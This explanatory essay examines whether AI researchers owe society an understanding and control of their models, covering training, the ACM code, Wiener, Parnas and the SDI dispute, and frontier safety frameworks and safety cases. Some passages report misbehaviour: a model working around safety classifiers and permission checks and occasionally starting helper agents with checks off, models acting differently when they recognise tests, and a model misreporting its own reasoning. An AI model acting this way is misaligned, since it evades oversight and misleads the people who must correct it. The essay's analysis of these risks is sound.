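# What AI Researchers Owe Society for Understanding and Controlling the Systems They Build

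## What professional duty, understanding and control mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers build models that write software, answer questions and carry out tasks on the internet, but they often cannot explain why a model did what it did, and sometimes cannot keep it within the limits they set. A surgeon or structural engineer who worked this way might soon have to answer to a licensing board. People disagree about whether AI researchers have a comparable professional duty to understand and control what they build. Some argue that developers, the companies and groups that train AI models, should not release what they do not understand. Others think that testing and monitoring are enough, or that careful developers should keep building because others will build anyway. Still others doubt that a duty would have much effect unless licences or law enforced it.

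Much of this argument relies on loose uses of "understand", "control" and "responsible". What they can mean here depends first on how people make AI systems.

### Training instead of programming

A programmer who builds a spam filter by hand writes rules, such as moving a message to the junk folder if it mentions a lottery and comes from an unknown address. When the filter makes a mistake, the programmer can find and read the faulty line.

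A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI models, is a very long calculation with no such lines. The network takes in text as numbers, combines them with billions of other numbers, called weights, by multiplying and adding, and produces a result. People design the outline of the calculation, but nobody writes the weights. They start as random values, and training adjusts them.

For a language model, training goes roughly like this. The developer collects an enormous amount of text and feeds the network a passage without its next word. The network produces a probability for every word that could follow. A formula called the loss then turns the quality of the guess into one number, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the word that really came next. At a probability of 10% the loss is about 2.3, at 50% about 0.7, and at 100% zero. Calculus shows in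 which direction a small change to each weight would lower the loss, and the training program moves every weight a little that way:

new weight = old weight − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes with that weight, and η is a small step size that the developer chooses. The program repeats this step many times. In later rounds it makes similar adjustments to favour answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. No one decides what a particular weight is for at any stage.

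The makers of a model can know every number in it and still not know why it acts as it does. Training settled on those numbers only because together they lowered the loss, and it produced no explanation of how they work. An engineer can rerun any calculation and see exactly what the network computed, yet have no idea why it turned down one loan applicant and accepted the next. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) that the strategies a model learns in training "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers". Interpretability research, which looks inside trained models to find out how they produce their outputs, has begun to recover some of those strategies.

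### Grades of understanding

A bank that has tested the loan model on 100,000 past applications may be able to predict how often it will refuse people, and which sort of people, without knowing why. Explaining one output is a separate ability, such as being able to say that a particular applicant would have got the loan if she had earned £4,000 more. Knowing the mechanism means being able to trace how the network's internal parts produce refusals in general, and therefore to predict what it would do with an applicant unlike anyone in the tests.

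A developer may correctly explain why a model refused one request and still be unable to predict whether it will refuse the next. A model can also perform well statistically while relying on a mechanism that will fail as soon as conditions change. Developers can't simply ask the model for its reasons, because its account may be wrong. Fortune (2025) quoted the Anthropic researcher Josh Batson on a case in which Claude described running a calculation and the team's tools found no sign of one.

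Prediction is the least demanding grade, and even that is hard for the most capable general-purpose systems (frontier models). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), a survey of the evidence with more than 100 expert contributors, describes the way such models gain abilities and behave as "often difficult to predict, even for developers" (quoted in Computer Weekly, *Second ever international AI safety report published*).

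Some AI experts dismiss the worry about opaque models because human minds are opaque too and we depend on other people every day, according to Fortune. The comparison is fair up to a point. A hospital cannot see into a surgeon's head, but it can rely on exams, references, colleagues in the room and long experience of how people behave. A newly trained model has a much shorter record. It also runs as many identical copies, which all share any flaw it has.

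### Parts of control

Controlling a system requires limits on what it may do, a way to detect when it exceeds them, a way to intervene, and enough time to do so. A driver has a lane and a speed limit, mirrors and a dashboard, brakes, and a safe distance from the car in front. For an AI agent, a system that carries out a task by taking actions in software or on the internet, the counterparts are the permissions people grant it, the logs and alarms they watch, a way to halt it or undo its work, and enough time to act between the warning and the damage. If one part is missing, the others may be of little use. For example, if an alarm rings a second after an agent has erased a customer's only records, it is too late to prevent the loss.

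Designers decide early on how much time people will have to step in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises a 1992 work in which Friedman and Kahn favoured open-loop systems, which recommend an action that a person may accept or refuse. A closed-loop system decides and acts without human oversight, so people can step in only once it has started. Even an open-loop system may leave people little real control, because someone who approves forty recommendations a minute has little time to decide on each one.

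A duty to understand and a duty to control are separate, and a developer might meet one and fail the other. A driver can control a car without knowing anything about engines, while a storm forecaster can explain the physics of a hurricane and predict its path for days but cannot change its course. The two duties are still connected, because somebody has to foresee how a system could exceed its limits in order to know what to watch for. Drivers don't need to understand the engine because engineers did, and because millions of similar cars have behaved alike. The developer of a new frontier model is in the engineer's position, and there may be no one else who understands the model better.

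### Four senses of "responsible"

Suppose the agent in that example did erase the records. We could call four parties responsible, each in a different sense. The technician who started the agent caused the loss, in the sense that it would not have happened otherwise. A safety engineer had the job of testing the agent beforehand. The company is answerable, meaning it has to explain to the customer what happened and why. A manager who read a warning and ignored it may be to blame.

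The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who distinguished between causing a result, having the duties of a role, being legally liable, and having the mental capacity to follow norms. Helen Nissenbaum added that answerability should be kept separate from the obligation to pay compensation. On Joel Feinberg's analysis, a person is at fault for a harm only if their act caused it, they made harm inappropriately likely, whether on purpose or through negligence, and the harm is of the kind that the act made likely. If the safety engineer skipped a test for data leaks and the agent erased files for an unrelated reason, the last condition is not met, even though the engineer neglected a duty.

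Professional duties bind people before any harm occurs, whereas blame is assigned afterwards. John Ladd and Don Gotterbarn, two writers on computer ethics, wanted duties to come first, because people tend to stop looking for who is to blame once they have found one person, while several people can hold the same duty in full. A researcher's duty to understand and control a model likewise applies before anything goes wrong. Whether the researcher has that duty is a separate question from whether ignorance excuses them from blame afterwards.

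### What makes a profession

Everyone has a duty not to harm others through carelessness. A professional duty goes further, and it falls on people because they have expertise and others have to trust them. Occupations that take such duties seriously usually control who may enter and discipline members who fall short. Davis (1998) writes in *The profession of engineering* that membership in the profession once went to people with a connection to large construction projects or practical inventions, and that it only slowly came to depend on a certain kind of knowledge, now usually shown by a degree, and a commitment to use that knowledge as engineering's code of ethics requires.

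AI research has the expertise of a profession, but Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, compared it with medicine and found that it lacks most of a profession's other features. Law and custom support a doctor's duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers in private companies have no equivalent of the patient, and their main legal duties are to shareholders. They come from many disciplines and have no shared tradition of good practice. They also need no licence, so they cannot lose the right to practise for negligence, as a doctor can. The ACM, the main computing society, once opposed licences for software engineers as "premature", according to *Prioritizing Policies for Furthering Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the United States* (2022).

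The field instead relies largely on self-declaration. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has a checklist that asks authors whether their research conforms to its code of ethics. *MLE Agents* (2026), a paper on automating machine learning engineering, answers yes, with the justification that the work followed the code. It answers no to the next question, whether the paper discusses both good and bad effects on society, and names the risks it has not yet discussed in comparable detail, including unsafe model changes. This candour is to the researchers' credit and suggests that the checklist does some good, although authors still assess their own work.

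AI researchers can have a professional duty even if, as Mittelstadt's comparison shows, hardly anyone can enforce it. Whether the duty exists depends on expertise and on other people's reliance, and AI researchers have a great deal of expertise and many people relying on them. On a looser conception of a profession, people form one when they openly hold themselves to a standard above what law and the market require, even without a licence. Computing has had a written standard of this kind for decades.

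### The ACM Code of Ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) updated its *Code of Ethics and Professional Conduct* in June 2018, for the first time since 1992. The code covers computing in general, and every member must commit to it. The 2018 version still appears to be current. In mid-2024, Wolf's *Annual Report of the Committee on Professional Ethics* mentioned a presidential task force on the code, but no revised version is known to have followed, and a year later the ACM's homepage still gave 2018 as the date of the last update.

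The ACM code has modest force. Under a version of the enforcement procedure from 2022, the ACM could respond to a breach with a letter of admonishment, a ban from conferences or from its publications, suspension or, at worst, expulsion. Mittelstadt points out that an expelled member can still practise, because nobody needs ACM membership to work in computing. Communications of the ACM, the society's magazine, reported around the start of 2023 that the ACM receives 5 to 10 complaints under the code each year, of which 2 to 5 fall within the code's scope and come with enough evidence to investigate. Mittelstadt also cites a study in which the code had little effect on the everyday decisions of software engineers and students, and a meta-analysis in which codes changed behaviour only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them.

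The content is more demanding than the enforcement. Principle 1.2 obliges professionals to report any sign of a system risk that might result in harm, and if their leaders do nothing, it "may be necessary to 'blow the whistle'". They should first assess the situation carefully, since misguided reports also do harm. The bar for reporting is low. An early draft, included in *Making a Positive Impact* in Communications of the ACM, referred to "serious personal or social harm", but the final text requires only harm.

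Under Principle 2.6, professionals should work only within their competence. Someone who lacks the necessary expertise must say so, and the employer can then allow time to learn, find a person who has the expertise, or drop the project. This suits a database engineer working on cryptography, but it suits frontier AI poorly because the missing expertise may not exist anywhere. In that case, the employer can only allow time to learn or drop the project.

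The ACM's Principle 3.7 deals with systems that become part of the infrastructure of society. In the 2016 draft, professionals were to adopt an appropriate standard of care for these systems, meaning the level of caution expected of a competent practitioner. By 2018 the ACM had added that where no such standards exist, professionals have "a duty to ensure they are developed". AI researchers therefore cannot use the lack of agreed standards as a defence.

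Principle 2.5 applies most directly to models that their makers do not understand. Under this principle, professionals hold a position of trust, so they should evaluate computer systems and their risks thoroughly. They should also take "extraordinary care" with machine learning. If no one can reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess it frequently as it evolves in use, "or it should not be deployed".

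The condition does not apply to a developer who can reliably predict a model's risks, however little they understand its mechanism. A developer who cannot predict them must either reassess the risks frequently while the system is in use or not deploy it. Reassessment assumes that the public is already using the system, so it favours release with monitoring, and in practice whoever finds a problem has to make the case for withdrawal. The second option favours holding the system back until the developer shows why it should be released. The ACM joined the two with "or" and gave no rule for choosing between them. It did not specify how often to reassess, who should do it, or what finding should end a deployment. The clause in 2.5 also does not address training, or whether a company that uses a model only on its own premises has deployed it. Principle 2.9, on security, leans towards restraint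 in a different case, where misuse or harm is predictable or unavoidable. The best option then may be not to implement the system at all. Xconomy's *New Ethics Code Urges Tech Firms and Coders To Avoid Harming Society* (2018) similarly read the code as a whole as a call to keep some products off the market when their makers cannot reduce the ill effects.

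## The view that developers should not release what they do not understand

Under the ACM code, developers who cannot predict a model's risks may either keep reassessing them while people use the model or withhold it. Some of the best-known figures in computing have thought that withholding is the only defensible choice when a system could do great harm. In their view, developers must show that such a system is safe before anyone depends on it, which is usually hard to do without understanding the system.

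### Wiener on machines that outrun their makers

Soon after the Second World War, a researcher working on controlled missiles at an aircraft company asked Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), for a paper he had written for the government during the war. Wiener refused in an open letter in the Atlantic Monthly, *A Scientist Rebels* (1947). He wrote that, since Hiroshima and Nagasaki, it was clear that "to provide scientific information is not a necessarily innocent act". He admitted that his refusal was little more than a formal protest, because the company could get the paper elsewhere. He also said he did not expect to publish any more work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

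Wiener objected to how the people who wanted the paper would use missiles, which they probably understood well enough. He thought a scientist shares responsibility for uses he can foresee, even if his refusal changes little. Thirteen years later he turned to machines that their own makers could not follow.

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) attacked the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone has put into it. His main example was a program that played checkers. It scored possible moves by weighting factors such as the number of pieces and their mobility, then studied records of earlier games and changed the weights to favour what had won. After 10 to 20 hours, it played markedly better than its programmer. Modern training works on a far larger scale, but Wiener had already concluded that designers and operators lose sight of many of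 the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions.

He granted that people may eventually be able to understand any machine, but he worried that they would understand it too late, like a driver who sees the wall but cannot brake in time. To prevent disasters, he argued, understanding should "develop pari passu with the performance of the machine", that is, at the same pace.

An off switch does not remove the problem, Wiener argued, because the operator of a fast machine "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who has sound muscles but cannot stand up because he receives no signals about the position of his limbs. For example, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output might go bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Wiener concluded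 that if people cannot interfere once a machine has started, they had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really want.

This conclusion applies only to machines whose actions are too fast or too final to interrupt, so it gives much less reason to hold back a model that drafts letters for someone to read than an agent that moves money between accounts. In 1960, Wiener asked scientists to think as hard as they could about where new powers might lead and rejected the assumption that using them sooner is always better, but he did not call for a ban.

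### Weizenbaum on programs without authors

Joseph Weizenbaum, also at MIT, had written ELIZA, an early chatbot. In a chapter on incomprehensible programs in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), he argued that institutions had come to depend on programs that nobody understood any longer, because many programmers had added to them over the years and then left. He had described the same problem on a smaller scale in an essay about compulsive programmers, who build large systems without a plan. When such a programmer changes something, Weizenbaum (1975) wrote, other parts collapse because their interactions are "virtually fortuitous".

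His student Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, asked who could be responsible for systems that had merely evolved and "simply cannot be said to have authors". She quoted Weizenbaum's 1972 answer that responsibility "has altogether evaporated". If nobody is responsible for what a machine produces, nobody can be right or wrong about it, and the people it harms have no theory to dispute. Users must either do the machine's work themselves or accept its output uncritically, and Rosenberg thought most would drift into accepting it.

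Weizenbaum's remedy was to keep computers away from certain decisions. *What computers shouldn't do*, a lecture slide from the University of St Andrews, gives law cases, psychotherapy and battlefield planning as his examples. It uses Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov, to illustrate the difficulty. Someone may know how Deep Blue works and still not know why it made a particular move.

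A review of the book, reposted by akito-fujita (2023), blamed the danger more on poor managers than on programs. It argued that a competent manager understands the basis of a program's decisions and stays able and willing to override them, and that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and answer questions about its assumptions. This was a good reply for the programs of the 1970s, which could print the reasoning they had followed, but it is weaker for language models, whose accounts of their own reasoning may be false.

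### Russell's comparison with aircraft and nuclear plants

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote in a statement to the US Senate that developers should have to "demonstrate rigorously to regulators that their systems are safe" before release. He made the case again in June 2026 in a Guardian article, *Will it take a "Chernobyl-scale disaster" for us to regulate AI?* According to a summary by AInauten, a German AI news service, he asked for licences and minimum safety standards before companies build and release frontier systems, as with nuclear power, aircraft and buildings.

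A building has to pass inspection before it opens, and an aircraft engine has to be tested before it carries passengers, even if its maker would pay a fine for a failure. Russell wants the acceptable risk to depend on the harm. According to the website Stellar Moments' account of a question-and-answer session, he suggested that a machine could be allowed to impersonate a human once a month, but that the limit for human extinction should be perhaps one chance in 100 million a year. That adds up to about one in a million over a century, and the 20% risk of extinction he contrasted it with is 200,000 times as high.

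Companies object that they do not know how to comply with any numerical limit on risk. According to the same account, Russell replied that this argument would be poorly received if it were made about nuclear power. If an operator could not say how likely a meltdown was, the regulator would treat that as a reason to refuse the licence.

A harder problem, as Russell concedes, is defining "safe" for AI. In Handelsblatt's *Es ist Zeit, den CEO loszuwerden* (2026), a January interview, he said that companies must prove that their systems are safe and benefit people, but that safety is much harder to define for AI than for an aeroplane, where it is fairly simple. An engine maker knows which failures to look for, but a general-purpose model can do things as different as writing a poem and attacking a computer network, and no one has a complete list of what it should never do. NDTV reported from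 an AI summit that Russell proposed that governments set a limit for each type of consequence. This would at least let them begin with the worst consequences.

### Parnas and the missile shield

A computer scientist once acted on this view to his own disadvantage. In March 1983, President Reagan asked American scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", was meant to shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. Its software would have to detect an attack, track the missiles, tell warheads from decoys, assign weapons to targets and check whether each shot had worked.

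In May 1985 the programme's office invited the software engineer David Parnas to join an advisory panel on this software. The position paid $1,000 a day, Parnas (1988) recalled in *SDI*. He resigned on 28 June and submitted eight short essays with his letter. Parnas (1985) stressed in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that he had no general objection to weapons work. He had consulted on many defence projects and spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft.

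He began by explaining why software fails more often than bridges. Continuous mathematics describes most traditional engineering, so a small change in the load produces a small change in the effect. If a beam holds ten tonnes and twenty, an engineer can be confident that it holds fifteen. Software has an enormous number of separate states and doesn't change smoothly between them, so a program that works for ten and twenty may crash at fifteen. Engineers can test a simple switch in every position, but they can't test a large program in every state. Computer hardware has many states too, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test one at a time.

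A missile shield made all this worse:

- **Unknown conditions.** Programmers have to build in assumptions about what enemy missiles and decoys look like, and the enemy could change them on the day. Nor could anyone predict which satellites and communication links would survive the attack. Software can tolerate the loss of some parts, Parnas wrote, but he had seen this succeed only where past experience showed which failures to expect, the failures were rare and independent, there was capacity to spare, and a missed deadline did no lasting harm. None of that held here.
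- **No realistic test.** Even minor changes to the software of a military aircraft go through ground tests and then flights that come close to battle conditions, and bugs still turn up in battle. The only realistic test of the shield would have been a nuclear war.
- **No time for repair.** Military software becomes reliable because people fix it in the field. The navy flew programmers out to its ships by helicopter, and Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. In a missile attack there would be no such chance. According to the panel he had left, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), the mid-flight phase of an intercontinental missile lasts 20 to 30 minutes, and the last phase may last only 40 seconds.

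Parnas added that the software would be larger than any before it, that different groups would keep changing parts of it, and that it would have to meet strict deadlines under a workload nobody could predict. He thought neither mathematical proofs of correctness nor AI would solve these problems.

Parnas (1986) argued in *Why We Would Never Trust the SDI Software* that nobody could ever have good reason to believe the shield would work, even though it might work perfectly. The shield was meant to let a country give up nuclear deterrence, and Parnas concluded that a shield nobody trusts could not do that.

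Some supporters thought that the programme deserved funding even if the shield was impossible, because it would pay for good research. Parnas replied in one of his eight essays that military funding of computing research was inefficient and ineffective. His deeper reason for thinking it unprofessional to take the money concerned what professionals owe to the people who rely on them. According to *Obligations*, a Stanford University teaching page, he held that the project would waste billions and give the public a false sense of safety, and that professionals are responsible for their own actions whatever their employer decides. He also held that they must ask whether a task benefits society and whether they are solving the real problem or just satisfying whoever assigned it. A consultant who believes that the real problem has no solution but keeps charging by the day fails the last of these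 tests. An association of computer professionals gave Parnas its Norbert Wiener Award for professional and social responsibility in 1987.

### The reply of those who stayed

The rest of the panel, known as the Eastport Study Group, met for 17 days that summer and thanked Parnas in its report. It agreed with part of his case. It called the software and communications the "paramount strategic defense problem", and criticised contractors who had designed the weapons first and treated the software as an afterthought that would make up less than 5% of the cost. But it concluded that the software was feasible with technology that could exist within several years.

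The panel proposed changing the system until people could test it. Tight coordination between satellites, such as preventing two from shooting at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20% and cause many of the reliability problems. If small groups of satellites could fight more or less on their own, engineers could test one group and infer how the whole system would perform. The panel also wanted extensive simulation and continual tests that would feed simulated data to the satellites in orbit.

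The panel pointed out that nobody can hold a full rehearsal of a nuclear attack either, yet the United States trusted its own missiles. It explained this confidence by noting that different kinds of weapon have different weaknesses and that one missile's malfunction does not generally cause another's. If a type of missile hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners could expect about 80 hits from every 100 missiles.

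That inference depends heavily on the missiles failing independently. If each has a separate 80% chance of hitting, 100 launches will almost always produce between 70 and 90 hits. But if all 100 share software, there might be a 20% chance of a flaw that disables every missile and an 80% chance that they all hit. The average is still 80, but one time in five every missile fails. The panel's loosely connected groups would have reduced this danger, but not if they all ran the same code and met a decoy it could not recognise. Copies of an AI model carry the same risk because they share any flaw in the model.

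The two sides also judged the shield against different goals. Parnas asked whether it could make nuclear weapons obsolete, which was the president's stated goal. The Eastport Study Group did not expect early versions to be "near-perfect", and thought it enough at first to make a Soviet attack less certain of success. A shield that lets some missiles through can be worth having for that purpose. The United States never built the full system, so nobody found out whether people would have come to trust the panel's design as the panel hoped.

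John McCarthy, the computer scientist who gave artificial intelligence its name, accused the critics of wishful thinking in a draft filed under his initials, JMC's *Statement on SDI* (1985). He said they had found real difficulties and jumped to the conclusion that no one could overcome them. He noted that bugs had caused far fewer failures in the space programme than hardware had, but admitted that his wider impressions came from the newspapers. McCarthy was right that no theorem ruled the software out. But NASA could fly a spacecraft, see what went wrong and repair it before the next flight, and Parnas said nobody could do that with the missile shield.

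### The argument in steps

None of these writers set out the argument as a list, but together they support something like this:

1. Releasing a powerful AI system exposes people who never agreed to it to a risk of serious harm.
2. Nobody may expose others to such a risk without good evidence that it is acceptably small.
3. For a powerful AI system, good evidence requires an understanding of how the system works.
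4. Developers do not understand how their most powerful systems work.
5. Therefore developers should not release those systems.

The claim about exposure is true only of some systems. A program that sorts holiday photos puts hardly anyone at risk. The argument was made for systems such as an agent that can break into computers and may harm thousands of people who have never used it.

Holding a system back until there is evidence that its risks are acceptably small can also hurt people. If a model would help doctors find tumours earlier, a year's delay will harm some patients. So whether a risk is "acceptably small" depends on the benefits, and somebody has to weigh the two. The benefits will often outweigh the risk of everyday errors. It is much harder to think of a benefit that would justify a substantial risk of killing everyone, so the demand for evidence is strongest when that is the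 risk.

Few developers would claim to know how their most powerful models work internally. Most of the disagreement is therefore about whether good evidence about a system requires such knowledge, or whether very thorough testing could provide it.

Some arithmetic supports the sceptics about testing. If a system has a chance p of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that it runs for n years without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the annual risk is no higher than p, a tester needs enough years without a catastrophe to bring this chance down to 5%, which takes about 3/p years. Russell's limit of one in 100 million would require about 300 million years of testing. Running a million copies at once would shorten this to about 300 years, but only if the copies failed independently and the test conditions matched the real ones.

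Engineers deal with this by calculating a system's failure rate from the failure rates of its parts. Three safety systems that each fail once in 1,000 demands will all fail together once in a billion, provided that no single cause can disable all three. Checking that condition requires understanding how the systems fail. The third premise is therefore close to right for very rare and very large disasters, but it is wrong for common and limited harms, since a bank can learn how often a model misreads cheques by testing it on enough of them.

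### Aspirin and anaesthetics

Medicine provides the best-known counterexample. Bayer began to sell aspirin in 1899, but John Vane did not show until 1971 that it works by blocking the production of substances called prostaglandins. Surgeons have used ether since the 1840s, and researchers still argue about how general anaesthetics cause unconsciousness. A rule against releasing what one doesn't understand would have kept both drugs from generations of patients. Drug regulators today require trials that show a drug to be safe and effective enough, but they approve drugs whose mechanism nobody knows.

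Defenders of the rule reply that AI systems, unlike drugs, can act on goals, copy themselves and change with each version. Some of these differences matter more than others.

Aspirin behaves in the same way whether or not anyone is running a trial. An AI agent pursues a task by means that no one specified, and may find a way round a safeguard. If it can recognise a test, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of what it will do afterwards. This last point is the best part of the reply, because it undermines the trial, which lets doctors use drugs without knowing how they work. The point does not depend on whether a machine can really want anything.

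Copying is a weaker point, because aspirin tablets are identical too, and one medicine even copies itself. The oral polio vaccine contains a live, weakened virus that can spread from one child to another and in rare cases change back into a form that paralyses. Doctors still gave it to hundreds of millions of children, although the United States stopped using it in 2000. How far one failure can spread matters more. A bad reaction to aspirin affects only one patient, so a trial with 10,000 patients is close to 10,000 separate tests. A single failure by an AI agent may reach everyone connected to the same network, and no trial can include many failures of that size.

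Aspirin is the same molecule it was in 1899, and doctors have learned about its risks over more than a century of use, whereas a new AI model has almost no record. This is a strong argument for testing every version again, as regulators would require for an altered drug, but it doesn't show that testers must know how the model works.

The medical record is also less reassuring than the objection implies. Hannah Greener, who was 15, died under chloroform in January 1848 while a doctor was removing her toenail, less than three months after doctors began using it as an anaesthetic. They learned its dangers from deaths like hers, and could learn that way because each mistake left the rest of the population unharmed.

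The counterexample shows that the view is false as a general rule, because developers can sometimes have good enough evidence about a system they do not understand. The view still holds for systems that could cause a disaster too large to learn from or that may behave differently when people are watching. Even the medical comparison leaves Russell's burden of proof in place, because a drug company has to produce its evidence before it sells the drug.

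### Releasing and building

A ban on release would still let a company train any model it liked and run it on its own computers. Many of the view's supporters are concerned only with release. For example, OpenAI's former safety lead, who compared AI to nuclear power plants, wanted "layers of redundancy and careful, time-consuming planning" for frontier releases (Chen, 2026, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

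Others object to building such systems at all. *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI ‘Could Kill Us All’* (Queally, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said that neither company was acting responsibly and accused them of racing towards AI that improves itself. Parnas also resigned, but he thought that the system could never be trusted to work, whereas Coxon fears systems that work too well for anyone to control. Withholding such a system from customers would not help much if it could already do harm from inside the company, or if thieves could copy its weights.

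Russell's examples differ on whether developers need approval before they build a system or only before they release it. An aircraft maker builds a prototype and flies it with a test crew before regulators certify the design, and could hardly prove it safe otherwise. Under the traditional American procedure for a nuclear plant, the operator needs one permit to begin construction and a separate licence to run the reactor. Requiring approval before construction makes sense where the first trial could cause the accident regulators want to prevent.

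A ban on building models has a drawback that a ban on release does not, because researchers may need to build a model to find out how it works. Russell's position partly allows for this. He told the World Economic Forum that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause covered the development and release of even more powerful models and did not ban AI research. Researchers could go on studying the models they had, but they could not be sure that what they learned would hold for a much more capable one.

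## The view that testing and monitoring are enough

Most frontier developers decide whether to release a model by testing what it does, because they cannot yet explain how it works. Defenders of this practice argue that developers owe society good evidence that a system behaves safely. They think tests, safeguards and monitoring can provide that evidence even if the mechanism stays unknown, as trials do for medicines. On this view, developers breach their duty if they release a model without that evidence or stop monitoring it after release, but not if they are unable to explain it.

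Many companies have turned the idea into safety frameworks, written plans for assessing and reducing the risks of their models. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) counted 16 companies that had promised to publish one before an international summit in 2025, and four that already had.

### One framework and one release

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which is voluntary and covers only catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July. Less than two months later the company released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical report of the kind developers publish with a new model, describes their tests. The models' successors came out in November, but the card shows well how the method works.

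The work starts with naming specific harms, because nobody can test for "misuse" in general. The policy lists four: producing known chemical or biological weapons, inventing new ones, sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and automating research so fast that the other dangers arrive too soon.

For each harm, the developer sets a threshold, a level of ability that calls for stronger precautions. A model reaches the threshold for known weapons when it could significantly help someone with, say, an undergraduate science degree make and use a weapon with catastrophic potential. The threshold for new weapons is higher, and a model reaches it only when a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

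Next, testers find out whether the model has these abilities. They often use a version without the added safeguards, because those would hide what it can do. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had passed the threshold for known weapons but not the one for new weapons, and said there was "some uncertainty" about this. It also judged the model much worse at AI research than Anthropic's researchers. Tests by METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, were consistent with that.

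A model that has passed a threshold needs safeguards, mainly classifiers here. These are separate programs that check messages between the user and the model and block those that seem dangerous. The public gets Fable 5.1 with the full set of safeguards, while vetted people and organisations can apply for Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers for hacking too strictly, accepting that they would block some harmless requests.

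The developer then has to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Under its policy, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report covers all the company's public models, assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, and explains whether the benefits justify it. The system card updates these judgements for a new model. In September the company called the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low". Misalignment here means a model acting on aims its makers did not intend. The company had previously called the risk "very low", but incidents in its cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

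Monitoring begins when the company's own staff start using the model, and should continue after release. Anthropic reports that its internal monitoring found Mythos 5.1 working around classifiers or broken permission checks, and very occasionally starting helper agents with the checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs.

If monitoring turns up something bad enough, the developer should restrict the model or withdraw it. Anthropic's policy is least definite on this last step, and it names no finding that would oblige the company to recall a released model. Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it is clearly ahead of all competitors with a model that can automate AI research but cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its competitors with models this capable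 can make such an argument, and Anthropic has not matched their protections. In other cases it would "strongly consider" a pause. The first version of the policy, from 2023, went further. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

The two documents therefore commit Anthropic to rather different things. In the policy, it commits mostly to procedures, such as publishing the reports, protecting staff who report breaches, and paying an outside party about once a year to check that it followed its rules. It presents the strictest safety standards as recommendations for the whole industry, which it cannot promise to meet alone. The system card records findings and the safeguards in place at release, and contains few promises about the future.

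### Safety cases

Developers can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable in a few paragraphs of judgement or in a safety case. Safety cases come from industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transport, where companies used to demonstrate that a design was safe by showing that it followed the rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that a company could follow every rule without asking what else might go wrong. In a safety case, the developer must instead argue that the outcome will be safe. Reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise.

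Buhl and colleagues worked out in 2024 what this would mean for frontier AI, and sketched a case for an imaginary model open to anyone with a free online account:

- **Claim.** The chance that the model causes an event with at least 1,000 deaths is below one in 10 million a year.
- **Argument.** The model could not cause such an event even if it tried, because it lacks every one of a set of dangerous abilities.
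- **Evidence.** Experts have said which abilities would be dangerous, the developer has tested for them, and outside testers have tried to find what the developer missed.
- **Scope.** The case allows for a year of better tools and prompting and for some further training. Once the model has improved by more than that, the developer has to write a new case.

Waiting for accidents could not confirm the claim in this sketch, because that would take about 30 million years without a disaster. The argument avoids this problem by replacing a question about very rare events with one about abilities, which testers can answer in weeks. This is clever and legitimate, but it works only while models are weak. Mythos 5.1 has already passed one of Anthropic's two thresholds for weapons, so for known weapons the company has to rely on its safeguards. For a model that could get past the safeguards, Buhl and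 colleagues expect developers to argue that it will not use its abilities to do harm, an argument that depends on how the model behaves when nobody is testing it.

Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board or a regulator decides. At Anthropic most of this happens inside the company. Its experts draft the Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, also an employee, decide whether it is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body of trustees, hear about the decision afterwards. They have to approve the report only when its argument relies heavily on the risks that other companies' models pose anyway. An outside review is compulsory if the trust asks for one, or if a model passes the threshold for automated research and the public version of the report leaves out important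 information.

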